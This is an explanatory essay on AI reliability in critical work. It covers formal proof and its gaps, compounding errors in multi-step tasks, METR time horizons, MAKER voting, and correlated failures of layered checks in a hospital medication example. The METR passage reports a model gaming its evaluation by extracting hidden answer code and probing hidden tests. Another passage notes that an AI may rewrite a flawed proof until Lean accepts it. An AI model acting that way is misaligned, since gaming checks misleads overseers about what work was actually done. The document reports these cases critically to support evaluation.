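Lean can check that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, but someone must still check that this is the theorem the paper claims. The two can differ greatly even when nobody is trying to deceive. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have wrongly assumed that it did.

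The 13% measures only one obvious kind of mismatch. A formal statement can also resemble the main theorem but differ from it in a definition or a condition. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Xena reported that the necessary tests on AI-written Lean code had still not been done systematically for this collection.

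Some statements are much easier to confirm than others. OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, takes nine lines of Lean to state. The statement uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Comparing those nine lines with the original claim is far easier for a specialist than reading the 199-page paper.

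A correct theorem can also come with a written explanation that does not match it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version and found that they contain different proofs. When an AI model translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so acceptance is little evidence that the original was sound. In this case the theorem may well be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs.

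Bastounis and colleagues argue mathematically that a faithful translation requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing, and that this is harder than any computational problem, including Turing's question of whether a program will eventually stop. This rules out a general translator that is always faithful. A mathematician can still check one short statement, which is often the more practical task for a critical use.

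A dispute over physics shows what can happen when the statement proved is weaker than the goal. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and described this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept unless the solver also proves further properties. This is one critic's reading, and some physicists who examined the proof defended OpenAI's claim. Running Lean again cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what the theorem means.

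### Which critical tasks suit formal proof

Software has the same gap between specification and purpose. Suppose a programmer proves that a medication-list program will never list a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A program that always returned an empty list would also meet this specification. The programmer could rule that out by requiring the list to contain every drug marked as active in the patient's record. But if a doctor stopped a drug in a letter and nobody updated the record, the proven program will include that drug every time.

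Formal proof therefore suits tasks whose requirements experts can state briefly and in terms of information the program receives. Examples include converting units, keeping a dose below a maximum, and preventing an agent from opening any record except its current patient's. Outside medicine, a railway could require that its signalling program never clear two trains onto the same stretch of track. Even then, the proof would assume that the sensors report the trains' positions correctly.

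Many critical decisions, such as whether the woman with the irregular heartbeat should take warfarin, have no such specification. A committee could write rules that approximate good judgement, and a proof could show that a program follows them, but the difficult question of whether the rules are right for this patient would remain.

The hospital could still use proof for part of the work. A proven dose calculator could require a unit with every weight, so that 44 pounds gives about 300 mg and a bare "44" gives an error message. But it would still return 660 mg if a nurse had recorded the child's weight as 44 kg by mistake. If miscalculated doses and missing or confused units caused 300 of Version B's 1,000 wrong lists, and the calculator prevented all of those lists, 700 would remain. Those would come from wrong records and from decisions such as which drugs to continue. If all 700 could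 injure a patient, pharmacists would still have to prevent harm from at least 690.

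## Completing tasks of many steps

A proven dose calculator makes one step of writing a medication list almost perfect, but the task takes many steps. The assistant opens the record, finds the letters, notes which drugs a doctor started or stopped, looks up doses and writes each line. An error in any step can spoil the list, so each step must be much more reliable in a longer task.

### How errors accumulate

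Suppose an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing all n steps correctly is then p^n. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete all 100 steps 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, per step. If each of the hospital's lists took 100 steps and every error did harm, the limit of one harmful error in 100,000 lists would allow only one error in 10 million steps.

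Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find H, the number of steps an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 69-step task about half the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do as well on a task of 693 steps. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, but a benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

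Both assumptions behind the formula are rough. For example, errors often cluster. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes for the 90% of patients whose records are simple, and gets 10% of the steps wrong for the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 90% of the 100-step lists without an error, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. Suppose the assistant divides its 100 steps into ten stages, checks each stage before starting the next, and repeats any stage that fails until it passes. If the check catches 95% of faulty stages, and each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the chance of a correct list rises from 37% to about 95%. This works only while the assistant can still undo what it has done. If it has already sent the list to the patient's pharmacy, it can't simply repeat the stage.

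But an agent can also build on a mistake. If the assistant opens the wrong patient's record at step 3, it may carry out the remaining 97 steps perfectly and still produce a list based on the wrong record. A check that compares the finished list with the open record would find no conflict.

### METR's time horizon

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

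METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality tests. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

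S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting S to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent takes. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR also counts work as one task only if it can't be trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a year's medication lists are a short task repeated a million times rather than one long task.

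### A constant rate of failure

A hospital needs to know how long a task the assistant can do with at least 99% success. Ord (2025) proposed a way to work this out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task lengthened by the agent's 50% horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

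Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by (ln p / ln 0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1.4% of it. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer adjustable parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI system, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, or about 25% as long. Ord considered this close enough to 32%, given the noise in the data.

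A constant failure rate fits much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 9%, and it was also low for other models. In METR's figures from February 2026, shortly before it corrected an error in its fitting, the ratio was about 15% for GPT-4 and 7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

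The next table extends both curves to higher success rates. The middle column uses Ord's model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and the last column uses METR's type of curve, drawn through both of Opus 4.5's published horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
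| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

The two curves give very different results at the hospital's target of at most one failed list in 100,000. If a pharmacist takes 15 minutes to write a list, the assistant would need a 50% horizon of almost nine working years with a constant failure rate, but about 44,000 working years on the other curve. Neither figure is a forecast, because METR's tests contain almost no information about failures this rare.

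METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human completion times are hard to establish. A few broken tasks would also distort the result, since no agent can reach 99% on a benchmark where 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, and if Ord's ratios hold, the 99% horizon lags about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. Ord put this lag at about four years when the horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the lag would be about two years.

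### Why success falls off so unevenly

In 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis. Zhao quotes Ord's new conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If that were right, an agent that had not failed in the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second, perhaps because it had understood the problem by then.

Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish that the failure rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. For example, if an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon over all the tasks is 4 hours 54 minutes and its 80% horizon is 43 minutes, or 15% as long. On longer tasks, the remaining successes come mostly from the easy half, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant on every task. Ord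 had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length were equally difficult, nearly all should have had mixed results.

Repeated attempts can help to show whether an agent's failure rate is constant or falls as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, the agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task about as often as it completes a single two-hour task, because each involves two hours in which it could fail. If the rate falls, the agent would be less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first, so succeeding twice at the one-hour task would be as hard as completing a single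 task of more than two hours.

In METR's original data, Zhao finds the opposite of a declining failure rate for the five leading models. Succeeding twice at a task was as hard as succeeding once at a task less than twice as long. Zhao also cites an analysis in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four (pass^4) was about 2.3 times shorter than for succeeding once. A constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

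But Zhao's result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that a long task behaves like a shorter one that keeps going. On METR's newer set of tasks, the result varies depending on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also accepts that the result may show only that human time is a rough guide to difficulty. The repeated runs do establish that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, which may be enough to explain the low ratio for Opus 4.5.

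If the assistant's failures are concentrated in the same way, the hospital could leave the difficult patients to pharmacists, as with the steady version. But it could not identify those patients by how long their lists take to write, because that time predicts difficulty poorly.

People's success rates may fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In the first METR data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also notes that the result could come from combining data on people of different abilities, much as combining data on different tasks can mislead.

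### The newest horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A horizon can be measured well only if the agent fails a fair share of tasks near that length, and METR has few tasks that long. When METR (2026) released its larger task set in January, it had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

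The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how quickly agents are improving than of what they can do today.

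*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) similarly finds that, across METR's 228 tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI quite well, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A medication list that takes a person 15 minutes falls in that range.

How testers treat cheating can matter even more. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. This reward hacking greatly changed the model's estimated time horizon.

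| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. But the first treatment is the most relevant for someone who has to rely on the agent, because an agent that copies the expected answer has not done the work, and a hospital would have no such answer to copy.

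METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

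### Horizons in real work

Success rates recorded inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring a model's training but only 25% for writing code for the software that runs models.

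From such data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Naam reports, Claude Mythos Preview has the same success rate on tasks of four hours. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knew it well could be up to ten times faster. Dividing four hours by ten gives 24 minutes, which is near Naam's figure for OpenAI. Naam thinks this does not explain the whole difference, because the companies' agents are newer than Mythos Preview, and extrapolating METR's trend to them gives 80% horizons 33 to 41 times longer than the ones he finds. His estimates come from a commentator's reading of company data,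 but they agree with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

### Errors in carrying out a plan

An agent can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and every fact they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

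In a test where seven models answered directly, without writing out intermediate reasoning, almost all got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

The models also became less accurate from one turn to the next. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A likely reason is that initial training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began, so after a series of wrong totals it tends to give another.

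Larger models completed more turns but were no less affected by their own errors. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected in this way. Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without it, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. METR's and OpenAI's results suggest that newer agents can complete much longer tasks. But neither organisation varied the errors in an agent's history, so their results do not show how newer models respond to their own mistakes. A hospital could reduce the risk by having the assistant write each list from the patient's record, without seeing its earlier drafts.

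### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that starts fresh at every step and solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Even a model that got 99.9999% of moves right would have only a 35% chance of finishing without an error.

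MAKER splits the task as finely as possible, so each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the current position and the procedure for choosing the next move. The system requests each move several times and treats the answers as votes. Before counting, it discards suspect answers, such as those that are far too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Discarding them matters most for the few moves on which the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

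To see how much voting helps, suppose each vote is wrong with probability e, all wrong votes agree with one another, and the first answer to lead by three votes wins. For every sequence of votes that ends with the wrong answer ahead by three, there is a mirror image that ends with the right answer ahead by three. The first sequence has three more wrong votes than right ones, and its mirror image has three more right than wrong. The odds of a wrong result are therefore

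(e / (1 − e))^3

If 1% of votes are wrong, the odds of a wrong answer winning are (1/99)^3, or about one in a million. The right answer usually wins with the first three votes, so reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about one in a million takes only about three times as many votes. A simpler rule accepts the first answer to receive three votes, however many the other answer has. The table gives the expected number of wrong moves in the whole puzzle if the votes are independent.

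| Wrong votes | One vote per move | First to three votes | First to lead by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,500 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 2,100 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

MAKER finished without an error, and did so again with the simpler rule. Judging by the table, the model must already be very accurate on each move. If it gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win. The calculation is also less reliable when voters share errors.

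### What a clinical or legal task lacks

The puzzle is unusually suitable for this method. Mathematicians have long known a procedure that gives the right next move at every point, so the model never had to plan. A short list of disks and pegs describes the position completely, so no call needs the history of earlier moves. Each step has exactly one right move, which makes matching votes easy to count, and a simple program can check every position. The result is strong evidence that a system can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the agent has to discover the procedure.

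METR's long tasks are mostly of the second kind. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Legal research can be similar. A lawyer may learn which question matters only after reading a case. Two lawyers can also write different arguments that are both sound, so their drafts would never match the way votes do.

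A program also cannot see everything relevant to a clinical task, such as which tablets are in a patient's kitchen cupboard. And for some steps, such as the decision about warfarin, no one can check the answer before taking the next step.

The hospital could split parts of the work on a medication list into narrow questions. For each of a patient's eight drugs, the assistant might answer five, such as whether the latest letter stops the drug and whether the dose has a unit. If each vote had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, requiring a three-vote lead on all 40 questions would leave errors in about 4 lists in 100,000, and requiring a four-vote lead would bring the rate well below the hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000. But the votes cover only the questions somebody thought to ask. If none of the 40 is about medicines the patient buys without a prescription, the assistant could answer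 every one correctly and still leave out a painkiller that causes bleeding when combined with warfarin.

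## Combining methods whose errors coincide

Voting cannot correct a mistake that every voter makes. Combining different methods, such as retrieval, rules and human review, can fail in a similar way, because they may all miss the same errors.

Suppose the hospital's model alone would make 20,000 harmful errors a year in a million lists. Retrieval prevents 80% of them and rule checks catch 90% of the rest, which leaves 400. The hospital then adds a checking model and a pharmacist. The table shows what happens if both do as well as they did in earlier tests, and what happens if the 400 remaining errors are unusually hard to spot. All the rates are invented.

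| Stage | Errors left at the usual catch rates | Errors left if the last 400 are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After retrieval | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| After rule checks | 400 | 400 |
| After the checking model | 40 (it catches 90%) | 240 (it catches 40%) |
| After the pharmacist | 8 (catches 80%) | 168 (catches 30%) |

The hospital tolerates 10 harmful errors a year, so 8 would meet its target and 168 would miss it badly.

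### Why the last errors are the hardest

The 90% and 80% could come from fair tests and still be wrong for these 400 errors. Say 17,500 of the 20,000 errors are easy to spot, such as a dose ten times too high, and 2,500 are hard, such as a drug that a doctor had stopped by letter. The checking model catches all the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, so it would catch 90% in a test on a random sample of the 20,000.

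But retrieval and the rules also remove easy errors more thoroughly than hard ones. If 100 easy errors and 300 hard ones get past them, the checking model catches 160 of the 400, or 40%, and the 240 it misses are all hard. A pharmacist who catches 87% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones would score about 80% on the checking model's original test, but would find only 72 of those 240. The hospital should therefore test each check on the errors that reach it.

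### The formula for joint failure

If the checking model misses a share a of the errors and the pharmacist, reviewing the same errors, misses a share b, then

share that both miss = a × b + covariance

The product a × b is the share that both would miss if their misses coincided only by chance. The covariance is the true share minus that product. It is positive when the two tend to miss the same errors and negative when they tend to miss different ones. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses this formula to show that engineers who multiply failure rates overestimate how much a backup helps whenever the covariance is positive.

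Of the 400 errors, the checking model misses 60%, and the pharmacist would miss about 56% if asked to review them all. If their misses were independent, both would miss 33%, or about 134 errors. They actually both miss 168, or 42%, so the covariance is about 0.09. Most of the rise from 8 to 168 is therefore because both checks are weaker on these errors, but about 34 of the errors get through because the two tend to miss the same ones. Their misses coincide, even without any contact between them, because the same errors are hard for both.

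Even a small covariance between the two checks' misses can matter. If both checks kept their usual catch rates on the 400 errors, they would jointly miss 2% by chance, and the hospital can tolerate 2.5%. A covariance of 0.005 would raise joint misses to that limit. This is a correlation of only 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The catch rates alone cannot rule this out, because they are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 40 joint misses.

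Coinciding failures do harm only when one component is meant to compensate for another's failures. When every step has to succeed, as in retrieval, coinciding failures help, because the same number of failures then affects fewer of the retrieved lists.

### Why errors coincide

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. If an outdated dose appears all over the web, they may all repeat it. Two copies of one model have even more in common, and prompting one with "You are a careful pharmacist" doesn't give it any facts the other lacks.

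Checks can also rely on the same wrong document. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, although no single component appears to have failed. A different model would not help, since it would be given the same procedure.

Finally, some cases are hard for both people and models. A pharmacist may misread a blurred scan of a handwritten letter just as a model does. Phoning the doctor who wrote the letter would settle the question, whereas additional readers could make the same mistake.

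### The experiment with 27 programs

Evidence on this point goes back to ordinary software. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer takes the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same requirements, and each version ran on a million test inputs. Versions failed together substantially more often than expected by chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the one problem they had studied.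 Ganssle, an engineer who edits *The Embedded Muse*, emphasises that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input.

Duplicating hardware works well because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time, so engineers had some reason to expect better results from redundant software. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software fails because of design faults, and that nothing guarantees separate teams will make different ones. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that minor differences in the teams' working environments would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures.

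Voting can still reduce failures. Suppose the three programs share a fault that makes them all fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs. The majority is then wrong over 30 times as often as it would be if the programs failed independently, but still only about a tenth as often as a single program. An engineer who assumes independence will therefore understate the risk, claiming three failures in a million.

Language models have revived interest in the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, whereas models now write programs cheaply. However, if one model writes all the versions, they could easily share more faults than programs written by 27 people.

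### Shared errors across language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of models' errors, covering more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the average was 60%, while picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

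Even unrelated models would give the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, just as students who have never met fall for the same trick questions. But some pairs of models agreed so often that plausible wrong answers seem an unlikely explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

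Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same basic design, or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. If the hospital replaced both its models with more accurate ones, it would probably see fewer errors, but the two models might share a larger proportion of them.

These percentages do not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. They matter most to a hospital that has two models write each list and investigates any difference. If the models gave the same wrong dose in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, comparing the lists would reveal only the other 40%. The comparison might catch a larger share of errors in real doses, since there are more than three ways to get a dose wrong.

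Kim and colleagues also had models judge one another, using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and to underrate more accurate ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A hospital that used an older model to check a newer one could therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

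Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents both fail. They registered their plan in advance and ran 18,000 simulated office tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent did its part and handed the work to the second, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always used a small model from the French company Mistral, while the researchers varied the second agent's model.

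| Model behind the second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% |
| A model from another company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% |

When both agents used the same model, the second failed in 92% of the tasks that the first had failed. When they used models from different companies, it still failed in 87%. Some of these joint failures probably occurred because the first agent handed over faulty work. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because failures also coincided when agents worked on the same task without seeing one another's output.

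Switching to a different model reduced the association in all three arrangements Bhardwaj and colleagues tried. Whether the new model came from a different company made no consistent difference. A hospital that buys its checking model from another supplier may therefore gain little more than it would by using a different model from the same supplier.

The models in the main experiment were small and failed at almost 40% of fairly simple tasks, so the percentages would not apply to a good medical assistant. A smaller test suggests that the problem doesn't disappear with stronger models. When xAI's Grok 4.5 was the first agent, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the second agent failed on all 33. By chance alone, both would have failed on about two tasks. Because this was again a handoff, the test cannot show how much of the overlap came from shared weaknesses and how much from errors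 passed along.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, which used data on computer intrusions and hospital readmissions. The agents in that study made joint errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Those agents were older kinds of machine learning program, which is further evidence that the problem isn't limited to language models.

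### When several agents help

An extra agent can make better use of the information the system already has, or it can bring in new information. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two by dividing the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

chance of error = lowest chance the available information allows + extra chance from using it badly

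A reviewer who sees only what the planner saw can reduce the chance of error, for example by correcting a sum, but not below the minimum that this information allows.

Ao and colleagues illustrated this with eight scheduling problems. Each appointment's record listed any outside provider who could take it. Specialist agents read the records and passed a short report to a planner, which had to assign every appointment or recognise that this was impossible. The planner and a reviewer with the same reports were each right in five cases. A reviewer that could open the records was right in all eight, after reading an average of 2.25 more records per case.

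The planner had already made the best possible use of its reports, so further thought could not have improved its decisions. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in practice, because it used only eight cases, designed so that the reports left out facts the planner might need. In many real systems, the first agent probably misuses its information, so a reviewer with the same documents would help.

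Agents also help more when they report different facts. In another of Ao and colleagues' problems, two providers must be free in the same time slot. Suppose there are 100 slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider is free in just one. Each agent may report only one digit. If both agents report the tens digit and the digits match, the planner may need ten yes-or-no checks of the records to learn whether the slots match. If one agent reports the tens digit and the other the units digit, two checks are always enough. The reports are equally long and accurate in both cases.

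Voting among copies of one model adds little reliability because their errors are correlated. In one calculation that fits Bhardwaj and colleagues' measurements, each agent fails 39% of the time. A majority vote of three would fail 34% of the time if their errors were independent, but fails about 37% of the time with the correlation they measured. The hospital would pay for three agents to lower the failure rate by only about two percentage points.

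The way agents communicate can also reduce what they contribute. Pan and colleagues warn that a chain of agents may lose details each time one summarises for the next, and that a coordinator can become a single point of failure. If every agent sees all the others' answers, the group may settle on a false consensus. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping judgements separate until there is a good reason to combine them. In the hospital, the checking model could write its own list from the original letters before receiving the assistant's version.

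### How one method can weaken another

The layered calculation also assumes that adding a method leaves the others as effective as before. Retrieval could break this assumption by making the assistant confident when it is wrong. Suppose that without documents the assistant is unsure about 10,000 lists a year and passes them to a pharmacist. With retrieval, it finds a relevant guideline for each, becomes confident and writes the lists itself. If 2% of the lists are wrong because the guideline is out of date, the assistant writes 200 wrong lists a year that would otherwise have gone to a pharmacist.

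Retrieval may still be worthwhile in this example, because it could prevent far more errors elsewhere. But the hospital would have to set its confidence threshold again after adding retrieval, using cases where the retrieved document is wrong. The numbers are invented, and how often this happens in deployed systems remains to be measured.

There is better evidence that adding a tool can make a model worse at some tasks, as search did on one health benchmark in the *FaithMed* experiments. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. For example, Westlaw's legal research tool may have removed citations to overruled cases but kept the rules from those cases, leaving lawyers with no citation to check.

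Two methods may also remove the same errors. Of the 4,000 errors that remain after retrieval, the rule checks catch 3,600 and miss 400. Suppose the developer now trains the model to obey the same rules, and this prevents 3,000 of the 3,600 errors that the checks would have caught. The model's errors fall from 4,000 to 1,000, which is a large improvement if the model is tested alone. But the same 400 errors still get past the checks, so patients are no safer. The training only saves staff some corrections, because the checks now catch 600 errors instead of 3,600.

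### What makes layers work

Layers work best when each one can catch errors that the others miss. Two checks have already missed all 168 errors, and one more would have to catch just over 94% of them to bring the number down to 10. Another model reading the same letters is unlikely to catch that many.

A source outside the hospital's records might do much better. Suppose 150 of the 168 errors involve medicines that patients have stopped taking or buy without a prescription. A technician who asks patients to bring in everything they take might catch 90% of these, or 135, which would leave 33 of the 168. The technician could be the more useful addition even if the checking model is better at spotting errors in general. For errors with a simple definition, a proven program is even better.

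The hospital also needs to measure how often its checks fail together. The most direct way is to run the whole system and count the errors that get through. If that isn't possible, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often small groups of components succeed on the same tasks. A computer then searches every pattern of joint success consistent with these measurements and reports the worst one.

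In a test of the method on 717 tasks, all four agents succeeded on 53% of them. From the results for each agent and each pair, the method could guarantee only that all four would succeed on at least 25% of the tasks. Adding the results for every group of three raised the guarantee to 41%. Without any joint measurements, the guarantee can fall to zero, because four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same task.

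An engineer could instead assume a standard statistical pattern for the joint failures and estimate its strength from the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case where the assumed pattern matched the results for individual components and pairs but not for all three together. The resulting lower limit on reliability should have been correct in 95% of trials, but it was correct in only 36% with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. More data made the result worse because it narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

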